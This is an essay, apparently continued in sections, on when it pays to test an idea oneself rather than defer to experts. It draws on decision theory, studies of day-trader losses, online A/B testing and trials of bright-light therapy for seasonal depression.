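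Experts are also prone to error where they see plenty of results but each cue predicts them only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with the results of a formula or mechanical rule. The formula or rule did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and neither was clearly better in 65. People struggle to detect weak patterns and apply them inconsistently when they do find them.

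In one experiment, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, so its only advantage was consistency. An outsider with good records and some statistics can sometimes beat professionals this way, without any intuition for the subject.

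Baseball scouts had fast feedback on which players succeeded, and teams had every reason to want them to learn from it, but the scouts did not use it well. They gave too much weight to a player's appearance, and teams overvalued running speed compared with patience and power at bat. Statistical analysts eventually showed them these mistakes. The analysts' claims were unusually easy to check because anyone could test them against past seasons.

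## Being likely right versus being able to afford a mistake

The baseball analysts turned out to be right, but the low price of their tests would have been just as good a reason to run them if the analysts had been wrong.

People who tell an expert "I can easily test it" may mean that their view is probably true, that it is worth trying, or that the test will show whether it is true. Any of these can be true without the others.

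### A remedy that will probably fail

Suppose Anna has had frequent headaches for years, and nothing her doctor prescribed has helped. A friend recommends herbal tablets, which cost £60 for a year's supply. A year without headaches would be worth £3,000 to her. Her doctor says the tablets are harmless but have only a 5% chance of working, and she believes him.

expected gain = 0.05 × £3,000 − £60 = £90

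So Anna has good reason to buy the tablets even though she expects them to fail. Buying makes sense if she thinks they have more than a 2% chance of working, because 2% of £3,000 is £60, the price of the tablets. She can do this without disagreeing with anyone, since even the firmest believer in modesty could accept the doctor's figure and buy them. She would need a reason to trust her own figure over the doctor's only if his were too low to justify buying. If he had said 1%, for example, she would lose £30 on average.

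A hiker who is 99% sure that a mushroom is edible is in the opposite position. He is very probably right and would soon find out whether he was, but he should not eat it, because a mistake could kill him.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example the Polish logician gave in 1931. A photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. He must consider both how likely fine weather is and how much he would gain if it is fine or lose if it rains.

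### What a good month would tell her

Headaches come and go, so Anna might improve for other reasons. Suppose that if the tablets work, she has a 90% chance of a clearly better first month. If they do nothing, she still has a 20% chance of one. Statisticians call the 90% the power of the test and the 20% its false-positive rate. A good month therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5:

new odds = (1/19) × 4.5 = 4.5/19

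That is a credence of about 0.19, so even after one good month the tablets probably don't work. If she stops taking them, waits for the headaches to return and then has a second good month on the tablets, her credence rises to about 0.52. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 people like her.

| Good months in a row | People for whom the tablets work | People for whom they do nothing | Chance that they work |
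|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 2 | 41 | 38 | 52% |
| 3 | 36 | 8 | 83% |

These figures assume that the months are independent, which they would not be if one long quiet spell at work explained them all.

Her expected gain of £90 does not depend on any of this. If she takes the tablets all year and they cure her, she gets the full benefit even if she thinks a new pillow did it.

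### What finding out is worth

Finding out has a value of its own when it could change a decision. Suppose the maker offers Anna a free month's sample before she buys. (To keep the sums simple, ignore any relief during that month.) The value of the information is:

value of information = average value of the best choice after seeing the result − value of the best choice now

If the month goes badly, her credence falls to about 0.7%, and she should keep her £60. If it goes well, which has a probability of 0.235, she should buy. On average, this plan is worth £121:

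0.235 × (0.1915 × £3,000 − £60) + 0.765 × £0 ≈ £121

She could have had £90 by buying straight away, so the sample is worth £31. It usually saves her the price of useless tablets, though it occasionally leads her to give up on tablets that would have worked. Even a perfect test would be worth only £57.

If the doctor's figure had been 1%, buying would have been a mistake, but the free sample would still have been worth about £15. Anna and her doctor could disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 1% and still agree that she should take the sample.

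In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value for someone who chooses rationally. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey. Torsell traces versions of Good's answer to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and to a note from the 1920s that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey never published.

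Good compares choosing after a result with choosing before it. Let g(k, j) be the value of act j if result k occurs, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, the person picks the best act for each result and adds up the values. On the right, they must pick one act for all the results. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. A government that can choose the best tax system for each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single system on the whole country, because it can still choose the same system everywhere. Anna can likewise ignore the sample and do what she would have done anyway. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, the information is worth something only if it might affect the decision.

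This proof does not require the person's view to be likely. Its conclusion is the same for someone with a credence of 0.05 and someone with a credence of 0.95, so it cannot be a reason to trust either of them.

The theorem applies only if the test is free, which Ahmed and Salow stress means that it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as requiring no money. They also stress that the gain is only an average, since any particular result may mislead. The test must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, which used it up.

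The person must also expect to respond sensibly to the result. Suppose the year's supply cost £1,000 and a single good month would convince Anna completely. She would then buy it after 23.5% of samples, usually without benefit, and end up £100 worse off on average than if she had refused the free sample.

Ahmed and Salow argue that a rational person can have reason to refuse a free look. Their example is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance reveals the position only to within one place on either side, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and lose. If the hand is at an even number, she will bet on odd for the same reason, and also lose. She can therefore work out beforehand that looking will cost her 60 cents.

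This works only if she cannot tell exactly what her glance has taught her. If she knew that it had left 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers dispute whether anyone's evidence can be hidden from them in this way. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, concludes that the theorem is false if stated without its presuppositions. The traditional defence is that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, a claim Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. On either view, Anna should check for hidden costs and for ways of misreading the result before she calls a test free.

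### Acting on an idea without believing it

Anna will take a tablet every morning as though it were going to help. Some philosophers would say that she accepts that the tablets work, at least for the purposes of the trial, without believing it. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, takes this distinction mainly from L. Jonathan Cohen. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. Alston adds that people can choose what to accept but cannot simply choose what to believe, so Anna can decide to follow the instructions on the packet even though she can't decide to feel confident.

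Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, a man planning building work isn't sure he can afford to do it all at once. He assumes that every contractor will charge their highest estimate, because running out of money would be much worse than having some left over. If he were betting on the final cost, he would name a lower figure.

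Conversely, a person may believe something but not be ready to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Bratman's cases, in which someone believes that a ladder is stable but won't treat the matter as settled until they have checked, because so much depends on it.

Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, objects that acceptance adds nothing to these explanations. The builder thinks that very high costs are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to explain his caution. Anna's case supports Paglieri's objection, since her credence of 0.05 and the value she places on relief already explain why she takes the tablets. On either account, though, a person's willingness to act on an idea is poor evidence that they think it is true, and no evidence that they should think so.

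Scientists face the same choice when they decide what to work on. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means thinking it worth developing and testing. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) describes nineteenth-century chemists who spent years developing John Dalton's atomic theory while saying they were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

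*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's view that choosing what to pursue is an economic decision. There are a great many hypotheses, and testing each one takes time, energy and money. The best projects are worthwhile whatever the answer. For example, before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it confirmed the particle's existence or ruled it out.

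Peirce's point also limits what a low price can justify. Fifty £60 remedies would cost Anna £3,000, as much as a year's relief is worth to her, so she has to choose the most promising. Which ones are promising depends on her aim. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, define pursuit as rational when it serves a given set of goals, and separate practical goals from the goal of knowledge. If Anna only wants relief, she might sensibly try the tablets, a new pillow and less coffee all at once, but this would be a very poor test of the tablets because she couldn't tell which change had helped.

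### How sure is sure enough

How bad a mistake would be affects how much evidence a person should demand before acting. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that it also affects what scientists should accept. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, someone must decide how much is enough, and that depends on the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that these consequences should be considered during the research itself as well as when deciding how to use it, and illustrates this with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

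Anna has to decide what counts as a good month. Suppose she used a stricter standard, which working tablets would meet 70% of the time and useless ones only 5% of the time. A success would then raise her credence that the tablets work to 0.42 instead of 0.19. But the looser standard is better for deciding whether to spend £60 on a year's supply, because missing a cure would be far worse for her than buying useless tablets. The free sample and the option to buy are worth £121 with the looser standard and £100 with the stricter one. If the year's supply cost £500, the stricter standard would be better, because they would be worth £64 with it and £18 with the looser one.

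Critics of Rudner reply that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether that is enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. His answer may show that somebody has to decide when to stop checking a figure, but it gives no reason to raise or lower the figure when a mistake would do little harm. The price of the tablets affects which standard Anna should use, but once she has chosen a standard and seen the result, the price doesn't affect how probable it is that the tablets work.

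### What a cheap test can hide

When tests are easy to run, people tend to run many of them, which produces false successes. If Anna tries ten useless remedies for a month each, there is an 89% chance that at least one will seem to work. She might then spend £60 a year on it and, worse, stop looking for a remedy that does work. She can guard against this by repeating the test, which need take little extra work because she only has to retest the remedies that passed. As the table shows, requiring three good months in a row would leave few false successes. But someone who has just had her first good month in years may not want to stop taking the tablets in order to test them again.

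A trial may also delay something better. Suppose the doctor had one more drug to offer, with a 40% chance of ending the headaches. Relief is worth £250 a month to Anna, so putting off the drug for a month to try the tablets would cost her about £100 on average, more than the £90 she expected to gain from the tablets. She could avoid the delay by taking the drug first, or by trying the tablets while she waits for her appointment. She could also take both at once if the doctor thought it safe, though she might then get better without knowing why.

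Rare harms are harder to deal with, because a short trial will almost never reveal them. Suppose the doctor was wrong to call the tablets harmless, and they cause serious liver damage in one user in 1,000. If Anna would count that as a loss of £100,000, the risk costs her £100 on average, which makes the trial not worth it. Yet a month without symptoms is almost as likely if the risk exists as if it doesn't. Researchers would have to follow about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

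Anna can reply that other people have already done this work, if the tablets contain something that millions have taken under medical supervision. That is a good reply, but it relies on the experts. She can risk judging for herself whether the tablets work largely because she has deferred to her doctor on whether they are safe. Many self-treatments depend on deferring to experts about safety in this way, and someone who distrusts them on both questions no longer knows that trying the treatment is low-risk.

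Sometimes the harm from a test falls on people other than the one running it. A restaurant cook who thinks chicken keeps longer than food-safety rules allow can test his theory for the price of a chicken, but if he is wrong, his customers will get food poisoning. Anna could also put others at risk by recommending the tablets. If the tablets do carry the one-in-1,000 risk and 200 people follow her advice, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will suffer liver damage. In principle, experimenters can count other people's losses along with their own and ask for those people's consent. If the cook did this, the possible losses would be large, and few diners would agree to the test.

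When a mistake would do little harm, people may therefore try ideas they think are probably false, provided the likely benefit justifies what they and others would give up or risk. Before believing an idea is true, people need either a sharp test that it has already passed or a good record on similar questions. How much harm a mistake would do doesn't affect how likely the idea is to be true. If the tablets cost £6,000, Anna should not buy them, but the chance that they work would still be 5%.

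## Markets, bets and business experiments

An investor can check her share prices every few seconds, so she gets more feedback in a morning than Anna gets from a year of tablets. But very little of that feedback helps the investor find out whether she is good at choosing shares.

One reason is that she has to know something other traders don't. Suppose forecasters expect a wet summer, and she concludes that an umbrella company will have a good year. She is probably right, but other traders have read the same forecast and bought the shares, raising the price to reflect the extra sales. Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information. In an efficient market, she can be right about every company she studies and still earn no more than someone who picked similarly risky shares at random.

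The other reason is noise. Share prices move so much for reasons unrelated to her theory that even real skill is hard to see. Investors often measure this with a t-statistic:

t ≈ (yearly excess return ÷ its volatility) × √years

The excess return is what she earns above a benchmark, such as the whole market, and its volatility is how much that figure typically varies from year to year. The formula uses a square root because, over 100 years, a steady advantage adds up to 100 times its one-year size, while the effect of luck grows only tenfold, since good and bad luck partly cancel out. The usual threshold for ruling out luck is a t of 2, which an investor with no skill has about a 2% chance of exceeding.

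An investor who beats the market by an average of 2% a year, where that excess return has a volatility of 10%, needs about 100 years of results to reach a t-statistic of 2. Advisor.ca uses a volatility of 6%, which it considers representative of American share funds, and gets 36 years for the same 2% advantage. An investor whose excess return is half its volatility needs 16 years. Even when the excess return equals its volatility, Firstlinks calculates that a manager with no skill would have a 17% chance of doing as well over a single year.

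Half the investors with a real advantage will still be below 2 when the time is up because their luck was worse than average. About 23 out of 1,000 fund managers with no skill will be above 2.

Checking the price more often doesn't help her learn faster. With her 2% advantage, she will be ahead of the market on about 50.5% of days, in 58% of years and in 74% of decades. She can learn faster only by making more independent bets, as the man with the knee could by finding 300 people like himself. Day traders do something like this by buying and selling the same share within a day.

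### Households and day traders

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households that held accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 at the market's rate and $19,100 at the most active traders' rate.

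Most of the households' losses came from trading costs, according to *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014). Commissions have fallen since the 1990s, so the same habits might now cost less. But in Taiwan, where the researchers had a record of every trade on the stock exchange from 1992 to 2006, day traders lost money as a group even before costs.

About 450,000 Taiwanese people day traded in an average year. Of the 277,000 who traded more than trivial amounts, about 20% beat the market after fees, but luck explained most of these successes. When Barber and colleagues ranked traders by one year's returns and followed them through the next, only the top 4,000 made reliable profits as a group. For every trader in that group, about thirteen others had also beaten the market in the first year.

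The best traders were skilled. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after fees the following year, while traders who had lost money lost another 0.29% a day. The best did particularly well with companies that were hard to value and around earnings announcements, so they may have had private information or responded unusually quickly to public news. The market was therefore not perfectly efficient, but fewer than one day trader in a hundred could reliably profit from mispricing.

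In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's stock-index futures market between 2013 and 2015 (futures are contracts to trade at a later date for a price agreed now). Of those who persisted for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage, and 0.5% earned more than a bank teller's starting salary.

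In an earlier version of the study, Chague and colleagues reported that the most successful trader made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Even that trader would have needed about 270 days of trading to reach a t-statistic of 2, which would still have been weak evidence of skill because the researchers picked the best result from a large group.

More Brazilians took up day trading during the COVID-19 pandemic. *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025) counted 968,512 people who day-traded futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023. Before costs, they lost 9.9 billion reais, or about 10,200 each. As a group, they lost money on 96.4% of days. No occupation made a profit on average, and doctors lost about ten times as much per person as students.

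### Do losing traders learn?

Some economists defend day trading as a sensible experiment. People don't know beforehand whether they have a talent for it, so they try it, then quit if they lose money or continue, perhaps for decades, if they make money. A newcomer could have good reason to start trading even though most newcomers lose, just as Anna could have good reason to buy tablets that would probably fail.

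But the few successes must be large enough to pay for the failures. Suppose 100 people start trading each year. Five have talent and each make £10,000 a year for ten years, while the other 95 each lose £10,000 in their first year and quit. Each year's 100 newcomers will eventually lose a total of £450,000. After ten years, there will be 50 talented traders in the market at any time, and all traders together will also lose £450,000 a year. An outsider can therefore use the yearly total to check whether the average newcomer should expect to gain.

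*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to Taiwan and found that day traders as a group lost money after costs in all 15 years studied. A few people with unusual ability may have had good reason to try, but the average newcomer paid more for the experiment than it was worth.

The traders did learn something. More than three quarters quit within two years, and those with heavy losses were up to 72% more likely to quit at any given time than those who were just in profit. But most experienced traders kept going even when they had lost money. In a typical month, those who had day traded on at least 50 days and lost money overall had a 95.3% chance of day trading again within a year, compared with 96.4% for those who had made money. The published version, *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), reports that people with a history of losses did 74% of day trading.

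Day traders' past losses were a reliable warning of further losses. For each day in their sample, Barber and colleagues grouped the traders who had day traded on more than 80 days in the previous year and lost money over that year. The group made money after costs on only 920 of 3,728 days. The researchers suggest that such traders continue because they are overconfident, taking too much credit for their successes and giving too little attention to their failures. But some may knowingly accept the losses because they enjoy trading, which would not be a failure to learn, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

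Traders may also judge their performance by the wrong measures. In *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?*, LeCompte summarises a study of 39,744 Brazilian traders, whose decisions to quit were associated with whether their last day had been profitable and how often they had won. The size of their losses and their overall profitability did not show the same link. A trader who makes £20 on each of nine days and loses £300 on the tenth has won on 90% of days but lost £120 overall.

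### The case for modesty

Lewis opens with his mother's bet against Google because modesty looks so sensible there, and he imagines several ways of talking her out of it. She would be trading against hedge funds with better information and faster computers. Most people who try day trading do badly, though she will hear mainly about those who got rich. Her whole family also thinks the bet is a terrible idea. These arguments are all based on how often people like her are right, not on whether Google's shares are overpriced.

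The Taiwanese and Brazilian records strongly support the argument about other day traders. She should start out thinking it very unlikely that she can beat the market, however good her reasons sound. Her family's opinion is much weaker evidence, unless they know something about shares.

But a long and profitable record would be a good reason to trust her over most other traders, since past performance in Taiwan was by far the best predictor of future performance. Lewis can accept this, because he already treats predictive accuracy as the mark of expertise. It is harder for him to extend the lesson to nearly every other belief. Researchers could count almost every losing day trader because the exchanges had recorded their trades, but nobody has a comparable record of everyone who ever disagreed with economists about the minimum wage. It is therefore much less clear how often such people are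 wrong.

### Right too early

An investor can also lose money on a correct prediction if it takes too long to come true. Michael Burry, a doctor turned hedge fund manager, began betting against American mortgage bonds in 2005. The journalist Michael Lewis tells his story in *The Big Short* (2010). Burry bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. His fund paid regular premiums and would collect a large sum if the bonds failed.

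Many of the mortgages behind the bonds had low introductory interest rates that would rise after about two years. Burry expected borrowers to start defaulting in large numbers then, probably in 2007. In 2006 his fund lost about 18% while American shares rose. Investors demanded their money back, and he angered them further by refusing to let them withdraw the part tied up in the swaps. The defaults came, and by mid-2008 investors who had been with him since late 2000 had made 489% after fees, while American shares had returned about 2%.

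The loss in 2006 was very weak evidence against Burry's theory, because he and his critics both expected few of the bonds to fail that year. But to outsiders, an investor who is early looks much like one who is wrong, and both will ask for more time. Burry's investors could have found out which he was only by studying the mortgages or by waiting until the date he had given.

An investor who expects a crash can lose money while waiting for it. Suppose a fund spends 10% of its original capital each year on insurance that pays out 100% of that capital in a crash. If the crash comes at the end of the third year, the fund makes a 70% profit. If it comes at the end of the tenth, the fund only breaks even. If the investors leave after two years, they lose 20%, even if the crash comes the next day. To profit from a theory about a crash, an investor has to be roughly right about the date and have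 enough money, or patient enough backers, to last until then.

Burry's success is also easier to remember than the failures of others. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. Burry's record is more impressive because he explained which loans would fail and roughly when, but it is still only one episode.

### Experiments on millions of visitors

Online businesses can get answers much faster. A shop that wants to try a new checkout page can show it to half its visitors, chosen at random, and show the old page to the rest. Holidays, news and the weather affect both groups alike, so any large difference in sales probably comes from the page.

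Suppose 5% of an online shop's visitors buy something, and a new page would raise this to 5.25%. The shop needs to show each version of the page to about 122,000 visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 50,000 visitors a day, that takes about five days. Most shops would struggle to notice such a small effect by comparing this month's sales with last month's.

These tests have humbled the people who design the products. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and his colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), by Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer, gives lower rates for products that companies had already spent years improving. About 15% of ideas succeeded at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10%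 at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search.

The designers were professionals with frequent and unusually clear feedback, yet most of their ideas failed. They could still have learned from that feedback, since the easy improvements may already have been made, much as traders quickly buy up the obvious bargains in a market.

Managers can be badly wrong about which ideas deserve priority. A Bing employee once suggested a small change to how the site displayed advertising headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and it waited for more than six months until an engineer decided to test it. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Trying the idea took only a few days' work, so the company could have earned that money sooner even if its managers' judgment had been no better.

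When so few ideas work, companies need to repeat their tests for the same reason that Anna did. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 80 help, and has an 80% chance of detecting each of those and a 2.5% chance of mistaking each of the others for a success. It will get 64 real successes and 23 false ones. Testing all 87 again would leave about 51 ideas that help and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't.

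A test with a clear result can still measure the wrong thing. A bug at Bing once gave some users much worse search results, yet the number of searches and the revenue per user both rose, because people who hadn't found what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements.

### A $25 bet on a particle

Yudkowsky recommends betting real money on one's beliefs, and gives as an example a bet he lost. Physicists had predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s. After experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. He had read fierce criticism of string theory, another part of theoretical physics, and doubted that theorists could be more than 90% sure of a new kind of particle before anyone had seen it. Physicists then found the Higgs in the remaining 10% of the range. Yudkowsky says he became much more confident in physicists'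 claims about dark matter and dark energy, and stopped making bets of that kind.

For simplicity, this example assumes that the particle, if it existed, was equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Someone who was 90% sure at the start that it existed would have been only 47% sure after the failed searches, so even odds were about fair. Someone who started at 99% would still have been 91% sure and should gladly have taken the other side of the bet.

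From the moment of the bet, the discovery favoured the 99% figure over the 90% figure by a ratio of 1.9. But the earlier failed searches had favoured the 90% figure by about 1.7, so the search as a whole favoured the 99% figure by a ratio of only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. Multiplying the odds by 20 would take more than thirty such successful predictions in a row.

The discovery settled whether the particle existed but was weak evidence about how reliable theorists' predictions are in general. Someone who had seriously suspected that theorists were usually wrong would have more reason to change their mind substantially. Yudkowsky argues that people with little direct experience should respond strongly to their first result and correct themselves later if they go too far, but this is risky advice for a day trader who has had a good first week.

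The bet was still useful because it made him commit to a view before he knew the answer, so he couldn't later persuade himself that he had expected the discovery all along. He paid only $25, and the physicists who settled the bet didn't know or care about it.

| Setting | Speed | Cost | Sharpness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term share picking | Daily prices, but often decades to show skill | Fees and possible lower returns | Low | High |
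| Day trading | Often a year or more to show skill | High for most people | Moderate after hundreds of trades | High |
| Betting on a crash | Hard to know beforehand | High if the wait is long | High only if the prediction includes a cause and a date | High |
| Online experiment | Days or weeks | Usually low | High for the chosen measure | High if the company fixes the measure beforehand |
| Bet on one discovery | Depends on the research | As low as the stake | High for the claim, low for general judgment | High |

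Anyone can check the results in all these settings, which may be why people so often cite markets as a place where it is safe to disagree with experts. But a share price shows only whether an investor made money, and it may take longer than her career to tell whether she did so through good judgment or luck.

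## Testing treatments on oneself

An investor can see their profit on an account statement, but someone treating their own depression has to judge the result by how they feel. They know how they feel better than any doctor does, but they can easily be wrong about why they feel that way.

### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter and lifts in spring. The standard treatment is to sit close to a bright lamp, called a light box, for about half an hour each morning. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book, Yudkowsky writes that by 2014 she had tried a small light box for an hour a day without success, but that a holiday in Chile, where it was summer, had worked. He concluded that she needed far more light than the box gave, and hung 65 bright LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom.

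By early 2017, after two winters, she no longer seemed to have crippling depression. According to a footnote, however, her symptoms were mostly cured in the first winter but only partly cured in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. Yudkowsky writes that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but he expects it to help often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that have resisted other treatments. In his *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote simply that the brighter light had cured her.

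This is better evidence than most anecdotes, because her depression had been severe in earlier winters and a standard treatment had failed. But she always knew when the lights were on, and the holiday in Chile changed many things besides the light.

The book inspired a randomised trial. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021) compared two treatments in 62 German patients over four weeks. Thirty patients hung 40 to 70 LED bulbs, costing about €350, in a room at home where they spent at least six hours a day. The other 32 sat 20 centimetres from a standard light box for half an hour each morning.

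| | Bright room | Light box |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score at the start | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| Average improvement after four weeks | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Patients in remission | About a fifth | About a fifth |

Very bright rooms did not work better than the standard light box. The trial was too small to show that the two were equal, because its results are compatible with anything from a six-point advantage for the light box to a three-point advantage for the bright room. In the version published in 2022, Sandkühler and colleagues concluded that the treatments seemed similarly effective. That would be good news for many patients, who can cook or work in a bright room but can do little else while sitting at a light box.

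The bulbs gave out far more light than the boxes, but less light reached the patients' eyes at any moment because the bulbs were further away. The average was between 1,400 and 1,900 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), compared with 10,000 lux from a light box at the right distance. Patients with brighter rooms improved by 16.7 points and those with dimmer rooms by 8.9, which suggests that still more light might help. But the researchers had not assigned the brightness at random, so other differences between the patients or their homes could explain the gap. *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light* (Meesters, Dekker and colleagues, 2011), an earlier trial, found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as 10,000 lux of the usual kind.

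When the trial appeared, one reader quoted in *Paper is published*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that it proved the book's overall point. Another asked whether it hadn't found that bright rooms work about as well as light boxes, which was indeed the result. The trial did not test Yudkowsky's narrower prediction about people whom other treatments had not helped. Two treatments can be equally good on average and still help different people. To test his prediction, researchers would have to recruit people who had tried light boxes without success and give only half of them bright rooms.

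The history of the idea partly supports Yudkowsky. According to Sandkühler and colleagues, nobody had previously compared a light room directly with a light box. But clinics had already tried bright rooms for up to two hours at a time. In *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of 24 people treated this way improved by at least half, compared with none of the 24 in the control group. A newer approach uses lamps with parallel beams, which imitate sunlight more closely. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to compare these lamps with light boxes, but gives only hypotheses, not results.

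### The diets

Yudkowsky's other experiments had mixed results. He reports in *Inadequate Equilibria* that he spent several weeks researching a low-carbohydrate meal-replacement drink and months adjusting the recipe, but it did not solve his weight problem. Neither did the Shangri-La diet, which involves eating flavourless, high-calorie food at particular times of day. He also admits he was badly wrong to endorse the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity.

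Yudkowsky did better with dandruff. A dermatologist had given him a steroid cream that didn't cure it, and eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff. He ordered a stronger antifungal shampoo than American shops sold, and the problem largely went away. Doctors often begin with the most likely diagnosis and expect the patient to return if the treatment fails, but he had not gone back.

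These few cases can't show how often his medical ideas work, because he chose them to illustrate a book. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a critique of his argument, credits him for including a failure but objects that readers still have no idea what fraction of good-looking ideas are actually good. The diets at least failed clearly, because a scale measures weight regardless of what the dieter hopes, but mood is much harder to judge.

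### Why people feel better anyway

People usually try a new treatment when they feel worst. Suppose a man's back hurts on 6, 10 or 14 days a month, and each number is equally likely whatever happened the month before. After a month with 14 bad days, he starts taking turmeric capsules that do nothing. The next month will be better two times in three, and on average he will have four fewer bad days. An unusually bad spell tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

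If he checks by stopping the capsules when he feels well, after a 6-day month, the next month will be worse two times in three. So there is a 44% chance that he will improve after starting the useless capsules and get worse after stopping them. If he had decided in advance to take the capsules only in the second of three months, the chance would have been about 19%.

Some illnesses also go away without treatment. Someone with winter depression who hangs up bright bulbs in February will probably feel better by May anyway, because the depression lifts in spring. Other care received at the same time can also help. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* describes a trial in which depressed teenagers in hospital received either bright light or a red-light placebo. Over four weeks, their average depression score fell 7.5 points from 37.3, but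 bright light made no difference. A teenager who received bright light could easily have credited it for the improvement.

A placebo can make people feel better because they expect it to. *BioClock* describes a trial of 96 people with winter depression in which 61% of those who received bright light recovered within three weeks, compared with 32% of those who received dim light. So about half of the people who recovered under bright light would probably have recovered under dim light too. The 32% includes natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any placebo effect.

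For a patient who recovers under a bright lamp, the likelihood ratio is 61/32, or about 1.9. If she began with a credence of 0.5 that bright light works better than dim light, her recovery should raise it to only 0.66. Combined results from many patients are much more informative. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of the Neural Mechanisms of Light Therapy*, an analysis of 19 randomised trials confirmed that light therapy helps with winter depression. The effect was modest, with the average treated patient doing better than about 64% of the control group.

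People who change their treatment often change something else at the same time. Yudkowsky set the bulbs in his wife's bedroom to come on at 7:30 each morning, before she woke up. If she then began getting up earlier, both the light and her new routine might have helped.

A nocebo effect is the opposite of a placebo effect: people feel worse because they expect a treatment to harm them. The symptoms are real, but the drug's ingredients do not cause them.

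### A trial with one patient

The man with the bad back could avoid most of these mistakes by running a trial on himself, which doctors call an n-of-1 trial:

1. He divides twelve weeks into six pairs. In each pair, he will take turmeric capsules for one week and identical-looking placebo capsules for the other.
2. A pharmacist tosses a coin to decide the order within each pair, fills numbered bottles and keeps the list secret. This is called blinding, and it means that his expectations can't favour the turmeric weeks.
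3. He scores his pain every evening but ignores the first three days of each week. This gap, called a washout, gives the previous week's capsules time to stop working.
4. Before he starts, he writes down how he will compare the weeks, when he will stop and what result would persuade him to keep buying the capsules.
5. He looks at the pharmacist's list only after recording the last score.

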